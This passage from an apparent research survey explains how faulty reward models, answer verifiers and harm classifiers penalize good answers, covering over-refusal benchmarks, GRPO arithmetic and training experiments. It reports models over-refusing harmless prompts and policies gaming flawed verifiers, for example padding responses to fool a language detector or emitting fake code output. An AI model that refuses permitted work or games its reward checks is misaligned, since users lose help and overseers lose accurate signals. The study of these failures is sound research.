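Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the model it started from, and β is a constant. The score is high if preference training made the response more likely. So the 41.6% means that Qwen's training usually raised the probability of the refusal more than that of the helpful answer. This is good evidence that the chat model learned to favor refusals, but weaker evidence about the scorers developers use in training.

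ArmoRM had the highest overall score of the open models on the benchmark, but it still scored the refusal above the answer in 32 of the 250 cases. If a policy sampled one answer and one refusal for each of those 32 prompts, training would push it toward the refusal every time. UltraRM made fewer errors of this kind, but it often scored a harmful answer above a refusal. Lambert and colleagues attribute that pattern to a focus on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety.

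*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the older test but measures over-refusal less directly. It gives each prompt four responses, only one of them right, which lowers the random score to 25%. The 21 leading scorers in its main table got between 88% and 97% on safety. However, Malik and colleagues describe each safety item as one noncompliant response against three compliant ones. If the noncompliant response is always the right choice, a scorer that preferred every refusal would get 100%. The table also has no separate column for harmless prompts. The older test is still the better measure of this error, although the models it covered are now long out of date.

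A benchmark's answer key can contain the error too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from educational testing to find questionable items, and flags six in the safety part of RewardBench 2. In one of them, a user asks for the script of a *Game of Thrones* episode. The key ranks a refusal that cites copyright above a short piece of fan fiction, so a reward model loses the point if it prefers the response that attempted the task. Six items out of 450 barely affect a model's score, but a reward model's training data may well contain the same mistake, with far fewer people checking it.

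### Penalties for sounding unsure

Reward models can also penalize a good response for its style. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the leader on RewardBench 2, with questions from four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers and left others direct. By their standard, a reward model that knows the subject should rank the responses in this order:

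1. Correct and direct
2. Correct but unsure
3. Incorrect but unsure
4. Incorrect and direct

The reward models' scores didn't follow this order. Their accuracy at choosing the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer was worded with uncertainty. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) had earlier isolated the effect by attaching different confidence scores to identical responses. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, whether the response was good or bad. Since only the stated confidence differed, it must have raised the reward score.

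A penalty for hedging discourages needless caveats, which are one kind of overcaution, but it also applies to honest caveats. A developer who wants the model to admit what it doesn't know would be penalizing behavior they hoped to keep.

The same thing happens, in a cruder form, with a verifier that gives only 0 or 1. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) notes that the standard reward for short factual questions is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an admission of uncertainty. Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a question it can't really answer. Six are wrong guesses, one is a lucky guess, and one is "I don't know".

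- Rewards: 1 for the lucky guess, 0 for the other seven
- Group mean 0.125, standard deviation 0.33
- Advantages: +2.65 for the lucky guess, −0.38 for the other seven

Training pushes the honest response down as much as the six wrong ones and pushes the lucky guess up strongly. If none of the guesses had been right, all eight advantages would be zero and the honest response would not have been penalized. The penalty on any one question therefore depends on luck, but honesty is never rewarded, so the penalties add up over many questions.

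*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves more generally that abstaining never has the highest expected score if a grader gives only 0 or 1 and always gives 0 for abstaining. This is because some other response has at least a small chance of earning 1. The paper discusses influential benchmarks that grade this way, but the argument applies equally to a training reward.

Removing a wrong penalty for expressing uncertainty can create a reward for expressing it too often. *Train for Truth* also tested a reward that gives 1 for either a correct answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty. After training with this reward, Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained before, abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one set and 27.5% in another, and its accuracy fell by slightly less than 15% in relative terms. The paper argues that these abstentions were not random, since the model mostly kept the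 answers it was confident about. Still, a model could get full reward under this rule by never answering anything, and the main thing preventing that is the pressure during training to stay close to the original model.

Efforts to stop reward models from favoring long answers have also led some models to penalize correct answers for being long. On school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues compared a correct solution of about 170 words, a correct one of about 480 words, and an incorrect one of about 180. An older reward model favored the long solutions, a well-known bias. Developers of newer reward models had curated their data to remove this bias, but several of these models were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was long.

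### Penalties for dialect

The evidence on dialect is mixed. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. They used automatic rules to translate the prompts and responses of 1,843 RewardBench items into AAL, then ran 17 reward models on both versions. Every model chose the better response less often in AAL. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and 12 of the 17 drops were statistically significant.

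One prompt asked where to euthanize a sick dog. When the responses were in mainstream English, a reward model correctly preferred the one that offered sympathy and suggested a veterinarian. When the same prompt was paired with the AAL versions, it preferred the refusal, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." Some of the errors went the other way. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, another reward model preferred a refusal if the responses were in mainstream English, but a response that gave out a PIN if they were in AAL. Lower accuracy means more wrong penalties and more wrong rewards, so we can't conclude from the 4-point drop alone that a policy would become more cautious.

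Mire and colleagues also tested whether reward models score text lower for being in AAL. On the machine-translated responses, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher. On pairs written by people, mostly tweets, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAL higher, and two showed no significant difference. The automatic translations may sound unnatural, and I'd expect unnatural text to lower scores in any dialect, which is a reason to discount the larger effect found with them. The tweets had no prompts and were very different from the text that reward models normally score.

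A newer study, *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), found a smaller and less consistent effect. Yang gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in standard American English and in AAL, each time with the same correct answer. Eight of the ten scored the two versions differently, but the direction depended on the task. Averaged over the models, algorithm problems scored higher in standard English, logic and planning problems scored slightly higher in AAL, and mathematics showed no clear difference. All of the effects were small. When Yang scored single words out of context, words found only in the dialect texts got higher scores than words found only in the standard ones, so a simple penalty on dialect vocabulary can't be the explanation.

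Yang changed the dialect of the problem and kept the answer fixed. If a reward model takes half a point off every reply to an AAL prompt, GRPO cancels the penalty when it subtracts the group mean, but it doesn't cancel a penalty on the dialect of the reply itself. Mire and colleagues tested for this second kind of penalty by giving reward models AAL prompts with replies in AAL and mainstream English, and all 17 models preferred the reply in mainstream English.

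Whether that preference is a wrong penalty depends on what the developer wants. Some users may prefer a chatbot that doesn't imitate their dialect, and Mire and colleagues mention a study in which AAL speakers rated an AAL chatbot less trustworthy than a standard one. The sick-dog example is a clearer error, because no developer would want help for a grieving owner to depend on the reply's dialect.

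### Verifiers that reject correct answers

Programs that check final answers in mathematics can reject correct ones because the same answer can be written in many forms. A program that compares strings of characters may treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different. More sophisticated programs convert expressions to a common form but still miss many equivalents.

*TinyV* reports the largest count of such errors. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times. They checked the answers with Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based program, and kept the 226,000 responses that were in the right format but that the program had marked wrong. Two other language models then regraded these responses, and the researchers counted a rejection as an error if both models judged the answer correct.

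By this count, 87,000 of the 226,000 rejected responses, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and disagreed with one. The most common cause of wrong rejections was ordinary language in one of the answers, for example when the response was "12 apples" and the reference was "12". The next most common was a difference in formatting, followed by a difference in notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. In a set of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejections were wrong.

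The 38.5% is the share of *rejections* that were wrong, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses. The share of correct answers that the verifier rejected must be much lower. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make about a million, so if Prime Verifier correctly accepted nearly all of the other 774,000, it wrongly rejected 87,000 of about 861,000 correct answers, or roughly 10%. The rate can be higher during training, where the researchers found errors in about 20% of responses on average.

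An estimate of 10% fits the other evidence. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, and at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct. In general science, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. Scientific answers contain more words and units, which may explain much of the difference.

A checker's settings also affect how often it penalizes correct answers. One audit in the survey gave four configurations of common mathematics checkers a set of rewritten answers, all certified as equivalent to the reference. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient accepted 95.2%. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. On answers like these, the strictest configuration would give nearly ten times as many wrong penalties as the most lenient, and a developer could switch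 between them just by changing a default.

A language model can instead judge whether the answer is right. These judges can recognize that "12 apples" and "12" mean the same thing, and most of them err toward accepting answers. The following rates come from studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed. The last column shows the difference between the average rewards for correct and incorrect answers, assuming errors are random.

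| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Incorrect answers accepted | Difference in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge on MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

The judge accepted far more wrong answers than the rule-based checker, but it also rejected more correct ones. Judges "mostly accept" only in the sense that most of their errors are accepting wrong answers, so switching to a judge won't necessarily reduce wrong penalties. AceMath-7B-RM is an exception to the pattern, since it is a learned model that rejects nearly two-fifths of correct answers. Its figures come from a different test, with artificially corrupted wrong answers, so the comparison with the other two is rough.

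Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker tends to wrongly accept or wrongly reject depends on what it tests and who built it. For example, unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, usually err by accepting faulty programs, because there can be too few tests to catch the fault. But when language models wrote more tests to catch such programs, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected a solution known to be correct.

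Even a checker that matches answers perfectly can penalize a correct answer if the reference answer is wrong. About 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, have errors. In one study, researchers collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as deliberately bad labels, and 16.4% of them were actually correct.

An average rate also doesn't show which problems the wrong penalties fall on. One verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Correct answers to hard problems are rare, so rejecting them does the most harm to a policy's training.

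The errors also cluster. If a verifier rejects correct answers independently 10% of the time, the chance that it rejects all eight correct answers in a group is one in 100 million. If its errors always occur together, because every response uses notation it can't parse, the chance is one in ten. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, although some of this may only reflect how hard the problems were. When all the correct answers in a group are rejected, the group provides no training signal for that problem.

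### Harm classifiers and the words they react to

A harm classifier learns from examples that people have labeled harmful or harmless, and it usually has no reference answer. It can pick up any feature that helps predict the label, including features unrelated to harm.

Suppose the training data consist of 10,000 online comments, of which 1,000 are toxic. The word "gay" appears in 60 comments, and 40 of those are toxic because people often use the word in insults. So 10% of all the comments are toxic, but 67% of those with the word are. A classifier that treats the word as a sign of toxicity will do well on this dataset, but it will also tend to flag harmless comments such as "I'm gay and looking for a therapist". It makes this mistake even though all the labels are correct, because the sample has too few ordinary uses of the word.

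Biased labels can produce the same result. Mire and colleagues cite 2019 research by Sap and others, which found that toxicity datasets and detectors were more likely to label tweets in AAL as offensive. People who don't speak the dialect often perceive it as obscene, so a rater may mark a friendly message as toxic, and a classifier trained on the rater's labels will learn to do the same. More labels from the same raters would only make the classifier more confident in this mistake.

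These two causes need different remedies, although the resulting classifiers may look identical. In the first case, adding more harmless comments with the word "gay" would weaken the false link. In the second, someone has to correct the labels.

A classifier can also be too weak to grade responses accurately. Mu and colleagues had models of four sizes answer yes-or-no questions about responses, such as whether a response contains an apology or judgmental language. The smallest model was right 44% of the time and the largest 94%. Policies trained with the larger graders refused fewer harmless prompts. The researchers suggest that training with the small graders mainly encouraged refusing.

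### Why most flags can be wrong even if the classifier is good

A classifier with low error rates can still be wrong nearly every time it flags something, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones by mistake. Out of a million requests:

- 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 95 of them.
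- 999,900 are harmless, and the classifier flags 9,999 of them.

That makes 10,094 flags, of which 9,999, or about 99%, are wrong. In general, if b is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate, then the share of flags that are wrong is

f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + d × b)

Catching more of the harmful requests hardly helps. Even if the classifier caught all 100, 99% of its flags would still be wrong. Cutting the false alarm rate helps much more, but if it were a hundred times lower, at one in 10,000, about half of the flags would still be wrong.

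The 99% figure applies to a filter on ordinary traffic. Developers often choose training prompts so that harmful ones are common, which makes a smaller share of the flags wrong. Mu and colleagues' training set had 2,679 prompts that called for an answer and the same number that called for a firm refusal. On those prompts, the imaginary classifier would flag about 2,545 correctly and 27 by mistake, so only 1% of its flags would be wrong. But if a developer used flagged requests from ordinary traffic, unchecked, as examples of harm for the next classifier, 99% of the new labels would be wrong.

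For a policy in training, the share of flags that are wrong matters less than how often its own good answers get flagged. The classifier might have the same 1% false alarm rate for responses and supply the reward, with 0 for a flagged response and 1 otherwise. If the false alarms were random, good answers would earn 0.99 on average and refusals would earn 1. Even a small reward for helpfulness would outweigh that slight incentive to refuse. But the same 1% could instead be every good answer on one subject, such as poisons in detective novels. Those answers would always earn 0, while refusals would still earn 1.

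## What does a wrong penalty teach a model?

A wrong penalty makes one response less likely, so other responses to the same prompt become more likely. What the model learns depends on which of those other responses are not penalized. If only correct answers are left unpenalized, it usually learns to answer correctly in some other form, but if refusals are too, it can learn to refuse.

### One training step

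Suppose a user asks about poisons for a detective novel. The policy writes eight responses: six answers and two refusals. The only scorer is a harm classifier, which gives 0 to text it flags and 1 to everything else. None of the responses is harmful, but the classifier flags four of the answers.

- Rewards: 0 for the four flagged answers, 1 for the other two answers and both refusals
- Group mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.5
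- Advantages: −1 for each flagged answer, +1 for each of the other four responses

The six answers have an average advantage of (4 × −1 + 2 × 1) / 6 = −1/3, and the refusals have +1. Answering as a whole becomes less likely, even though two of the answers scored as well as the refusals.

If the classifier had made no mistakes, all eight responses would have scored 1 and every advantage would have been zero. Everything the policy learned from this prompt therefore came from the four errors.

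Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a formula for the size of the push. Let q be the probability of refusing, and treat all answers as one choice and all refusals as another. An update then changes the log-odds of refusing, log(q / (1 − q)), in proportion to

q(1 − q) × (average advantage of refusals − average advantage of answers)

Here that is 0.25 × 0.75 × 4/3 = 0.25. Raising the log-odds by 0.25 in one step would increase the chance of refusing from 25% to 30%. Real training takes many far smaller steps.

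The policy learns nothing from a group of eight flagged answers, but if one of the eight responses is a refusal, the refusal gets an advantage of +2.65 and each flagged answer gets −0.38. A policy that refuses 1% of the time produces at least one refusal in about 8% of groups of eight, and one that refuses 25% of the time does so in about 90%. The same faulty scorer therefore affects a model much more if it already refuses fairly often.

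Rad and colleagues point out that this kind of training can't create a response whose starting probability is zero, so a model that never refuses can't learn to refuse this way. When Egashira and colleagues rigged a verifier to accept any response containing the word "python", the rule had no effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, because that model never wrote the word. Most chat models do refuse sometimes, because developers want them to refuse harmful requests.

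### When refusing earns more than answering

Most developers also reward helpfulness, which encourages the model to answer rather than refuse. Let h be the reward for a helpful answer, c the penalty for a flag, and r the share of good answers that the scorer wrongly flags. (These letters have other meanings in the formula for filters.) A refusal earns 0.

- Average reward for answering: h − r × c
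- Average reward for refusing: 0

Refusing wins when r × c is greater than h, that is, when

r > h / c

If a helpful answer earns 1 point and a flag subtracts 10, refusing scores better on average once the scorer flags more than 10% of good answers. If a flag subtracts 99, perhaps because the developer considers a harmful answer 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, that threshold falls to about 1%. The developer can't apply the larger penalty only to correct flags, so penalizing real harm more heavily also increases the penalty for good answers that are wrongly flagged.

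If the reward covers only harmlessness, h is 0 and any r above zero favors refusal. If false flags are rare and random, this incentive is tiny, and whether it matters depends on how strongly the KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting behavior. A standard result is that the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward / β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

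The table applies this to a model that initially refuses 2% of harmless prompts and a scorer that wrongly flags 1% of good answers overall. It shows the refusal rate the model would approach with unlimited training on the raw rewards.

| Where the false flags fall | β = 0.1 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| At random on all answers | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| Always on the same 1% of answers to each prompt | 2.02% | 2.02% |
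| On every answer to 1% of the prompts | 99.8% on those prompts | nearly 100% on those prompts |

A β of 0.001 is the value DeepSeek used for its reasoning model. A real run would stop long before reaching 99.8%, but the other two rows show how much the pattern matters. If the classifier always objects to the same few answers, the policy can switch to other answers and hardly refuses more. If it objects to every answer on a subject, even a strong KL penalty doesn't keep the policy from refusing. (The calculation treats each prompt separately, although in practice caution learned on one prompt can spread to others.)

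### Random errors and the size of the signal

The factor by which random errors shrink the reward gap between good and bad responses, 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, is Youden's J again, now as a measure of the scorer instead of the finished model. Rad and colleagues worked out what it does over a whole training run. They let p be the probability of a bad response and derived, for GRPO without a KL penalty,

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

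where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, bad responses die out. If it is zero, the scorer provides no direction. If it is negative, bad responses take over.

The formula is consistent with the refusal condition. The bad response to a harmless prompt is a refusal, which is always rewarded when the reward measures only harmlessness. The rate of wrong rewards is therefore 1, and J = 1 − 1 − r = −r, which is negative for any r above zero. In the eight-response example, r is 4/6, so J is −2/3. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.5 gives −4/3, which equals the answers' −1/3 minus the refusals' +1.

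To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python programming problems and randomly flipped some of the unit test results. They ran each setting five times and counted how many of 594 other problems the model solved on the first try. Before training, it solved 12.8% of them.

| Correct programs rejected | Incorrect programs accepted | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
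| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model still improved when the verifier rejected 70% of its correct programs, but it lost nearly all of its ability when the reward was only slightly worse than useless. The second result may exaggerate the effect of J, because the training software also gave zero reward to responses that exceeded the length limit, and a failing model may write more of them.

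The two middle rows have the same J, but wrong penalties did less damage than wrong rewards. This may be because the formula divides J by σ. When correct programs are rare and the verifier rejects most of them, nearly every reward is 0, so σ is small and the few rewarded programs are strongly reinforced. At the start of training, J / σ is about 1.6 with wrong penalties only and 0.7 with wrong rewards only. The order reverses if the model is already right most of the time. At 95% good responses, the values are about 0.7 and 2.5, respectively. A chat model usually answers harmless questions properly before safety training begins, so the finding from programming that wrong penalties do less damage may not apply to it.

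In Rad and colleagues' theory, noise with a positive J changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. They estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5. The experiment fits this theory but can't confirm it, because training stopped after two passes through the problems, when the noisy runs were still behind. If training includes a KL penalty, the theory implies that the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and that point depends on J. A noisy scorer can then leave the model worse, however long it trains.

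### How much noise is tolerable?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report the most encouraging results in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, grouped the responses by problem, and inverted every test result in randomly chosen groups. With 20% of groups inverted, the model's score on other problems stayed within 1 percentage point of the 89.0% it reached with correct rewards. The score was 2 points lower with 30% inverted and dropped sharply at 40%.

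The title overstates these results. With 90 validation problems and three to six runs per setting, the 95% interval for the effect of 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Inverting a whole group is also an unusually mild error. It reverses every advantage in the group, so if it happens 20% of the time, the average training signal still points in the right direction, at 60% of its correct strength. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the results for individual responses at a rate of only 10%, the model's best score fell from 90.0% to 86.4%, though they ran this setting only twice.

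The errors were redrawn each time the model saw a problem, so no type of answer was always penalized, whereas real scorers keep making the same kinds of mistakes. In single runs with an AI judge in place of the tests, the best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. The untrained model scored 48.7%, so training with even the weaker judge helped a lot, but it reduced the best score far more than moderate random noise did. The judges differed in both how often they erred and what kinds of errors they made, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

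The effect of wrong rewards also depends on the model being trained. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when all were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning. In another study they cover, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

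Qwen models may tolerate wrong rewards unusually well. One group trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, and its score on the same mathematics test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the gain must have come from something else. Researchers disagree about whether training amplified good behavior the model already had or whether the test questions were in its pretraining data. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so the published findings on noise tolerance are hard to generalize to other models.

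### What policies do about systematic penalties

Random errors give the policy nothing to avoid. To see what happens when there is something to avoid, Egashira and colleagues used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which they could always compute the true score. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four responses to each problem, and gave the verifier a different fault in each run. Then they tested the trained models on 500 more sums. The table shows the share of correct responses.

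| Verifier during training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without the mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
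| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that systematic wrong penalties mostly delay learning, much as random noise does. The evidence for this is good for Qwen, which lost no more than 2 points under any kind of wrong penalty. OLMo lost 9 points when the verifier required the mark and 13.5 when it rejected half of correct answers at random. More training might have closed those gaps, but the published runs don't show that.

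In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was almost all of them. Then Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo kept using English but added repetitive English words to its responses, so the language detector misidentified their language. Both models went on to learn the arithmetic, after a longer delay than in the other tests.

"Delay" here describes accuracy at arithmetic, and developers want more than accuracy. A developer who wanted sums explained in English would have seen a slow run with a good final score, but would have ended up with a model that answers in Chinese. The wrong penalties had the lasting effect of teaching the policy to drop the penalized feature.

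Wrong rejections by real verifiers also lower accuracy somewhat. Gupta and Joshi cite a result from *TinyV* in which a policy trained with an ordinary rule-based checker scored 51.8, compared with 54.5 when a second checker corrected the wrong rejections.

Egashira and colleagues argue that if a verifier rejects every response on a subject, performance on that subject can at best plateau during training. They didn't test this experimentally, but it follows from the formula for the advantage.

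### Why refusal is a different kind of escape

In arithmetic, a policy can still learn the task when the verifier rejects nearly all of its good answers. But in the eight-response example, a few false flags push the policy toward doing nothing useful. I think the results differ because of what a response needs to avoid the penalty.

The arithmetic verifier gives 0 to every incorrect response, including a refusal. A policy that avoids English must still get the sum right to earn any reward, so the penalty changes the form of the answer but not the incentive to be correct. A harm classifier, by contrast, gives a refusal full marks. If it also flags every answer on some subject, there is no plateau, because one refusal in a group of eight is enough to push the policy strongly toward refusing.

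This is an inference, because neither Rad and colleagues nor Egashira and colleagues trained a policy on requests that it could refuse. But the runs with "python" are a fair comparison, because a response could also receive full reward there without being correct. The policies learned to write something that looked like Python code and then give an arbitrary number as its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

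In a follow-up, Egashira and colleagues made the "python" rule work only some of the time. When it accepted 80% of such responses, Qwen began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. When it accepted 50%, the policies didn't exploit the rule, and training went almost as well as with a correct verifier. A correct answer always earned 1, so the shortcut earned less on average. This fits the refusal condition, under which the useless response wins only if it earns at least as much as the useful one.

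Another follow-up comes closer to the safety case by combining a wrong penalty with an easy way to earn reward. The verifier rejected responses in English and also accepted incorrect responses in other languages if they contained "Certainly". Each fault alone had either delayed OLMo or left it on a plateau, but together they caused a complete collapse. Qwen was only delayed, because it had switched to Chinese and so rarely wrote "Certainly". One collapse in one model isn't much evidence, and a milder penalty on the formatting mark made little difference when combined with the same shortcuts. But the collapse shows that a wrong penalty can do much more harm when the model has another way to earn the reward.

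How common the escape is at the start of training also matters. Egashira and colleagues tried dozens of three-word phrases, each in a separate run where the verifier accepted any response containing the phrase. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of early responses, and those responses were usually worse than average. The model learned to repeat its instructions over and over, and its true score was 0.02 out of 1. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse responses, but it appeared in only 5.9% of early responses. The model stopped using the phrase and scored 0.89. By analogy, a model that rarely refuses, and whose answers usually aren't penalized, might stop refusing harmless requests even if some scores are wrong.

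If a harm classifier reacts to a word such as "kill", a model can also avoid the penalty by answering without that word, which can earn the same reward as refusing. According to Rad and colleagues' theory, when several kinds of response earn the same reward, the one that is most common at the start of training tends to displace the others. So a model that can easily say "end the process" may learn a harmless change of wording, while one that already refuses a quarter of such requests is more likely to learn to refuse.

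The theory fits at least one case of real safety training. The OpenAI policy that refused every harmless prompt had learned from a reward model that scored refusals about as highly as helpful answers, so the policy could avoid penalties by refusing and lose almost no reward. But the data had other flaws, and no one tested the effect of changing only the score for refusals.

### The opposite case: penalizing "I don't know"

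If this explanation is right, wrong penalties shouldn't always make a model cautious. When a model is penalized for caution but can avoid the penalty by being careless, it should become careless. For example, grading that gives "I don't know" the same 0 as a wrong answer should encourage guessing, because a guess is sometimes right and scores above 0.

Most benchmarks grade this way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular ones and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide suggests that an admission of ignorance may score below an answer rated "fair" that contains made-up facts.

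Now let a wrong answer cost L points, and let e be the chance that the model's best guess is wrong.

- Average score for guessing: (1 − e) − e × L = 1 − e × (1 + L)
- Score for "I don't know": 0

Admitting ignorance has a higher expected score than answering when e > 1 / (1 + L). This is the refusal condition with h = 1 and c = 1 + L, except that e measures real errors instead of the false alarms measured by r. The value of c is 1 + L because a mistake turns a gain of 1 into a loss of L. With no penalty (L = 0), e would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. With L = 3, the model should admit ignorance when its chance of being wrong is above 25%.

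*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. An instruction might say to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, by the same team (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), tests the idea on 4,326 short factual questions. It uses a simple method to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and says it doesn't know if the answers conflict. The table shows average scores when the questions didn't mention a scoring rule.

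| Model | No penalty, before → after | Wrong answers cost 1, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's score under ordinary grading and raised it when mistakes were penalized. A developer choosing by accuracy would leave the check out. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini on these questions, although o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

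These comparisons involve no training, so they show which behavior a grading rule favors, not what a model learns from it. Training experiments give consistent results. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning and found that it directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Too high a reward reverses the incentive, as it did for the model in *Train for Truth* that earned full marks for admitting uncertainty.

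## How does caution spread to whole kinds of request?

A model can learn to refuse harmless requests that no scorer ever penalized it for answering. Each training step changes parameters that the model uses for many prompts, so training on one request also affects its responses to similar ones. A wrong penalty can therefore make the model overcautious about more than the request that was penalized. Caution can also spread this way when every label is correct, so the same process could explain overcaution without any wrong penalties.

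### Words that become a sign to refuse

Suppose every training prompt that contains "kill" or "bomb" asks for help with violence and is paired with a refusal. A model could fit these examples equally well by refusing requests for help with violence or by refusing any request that contains those words. If it learns the second rule, it will also refuse to explain how to kill a Python process.

Models can learn to associate refusal with harmless phrases as well as alarming words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as customers. If training pairs this request with a refusal, the model may come to associate refusing with "create a video", or even with "can you help me". The paper calls such harmless parts of a harmful request *refusal triggers*.

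To test the idea, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts to remove only the harmful intent. A request for help breaking into a locked filing cabinet, for example, became a request for help opening one legally. They then took a version of Llama 3 that rarely refuses anything and trained it on the original harmful prompts paired with refusals. Before training, the model refused 3.6% of the rewritten, harmless prompts. After training on the refusals alone, it refused all of them. When ordinary harmless prompts with helpful answers got 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71%. With looser rewrites that dropped details such as the filing cabinet, the refusal rate fell to 45%, so the refusals depended on how closely a prompt resembled the training data.

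Xue and colleagues compared two sets of harmless examples, a general collection of everyday instructions and prompts built from the triggers themselves, and found that the choice made a large difference.

| Training | Refuses school math | Refuses hard OR-Bench prompts | Answers harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16.8% | 84.6% |
| Supervised, about 22,000 general examples | 95.8% | 99.9% | 0% |
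| Supervised, 248 matched examples | 1.0% | 59.2% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, general examples | 0% | 98.5% | 0.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, matched examples | 0% | 57.1% | 9.7% |

Any developer would notice a model that refuses 96% of school math problems, but that result is extreme. A Qwen model trained the same way refused 30%. The OR-Bench column is more informative because refusals of borderline prompts rose enormously under both kinds of training. The 248 matched examples reduced these refusals far more than thousands of general ones did, presumably because they paired the same wording with a different correct response. The model still refused more than half of the borderline prompts, and it complied with slightly more of the harmful requests.

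The wording of the refusals may matter too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides each response used in safety training into a refusal statement, such as "I can't help with that", and a rationale, and finds that the statement contributes significantly to needless refusals. Formulaic openings also made models more sensitive to surface cues, even when the openings didn't explicitly refuse.

### Why similar prompts move together

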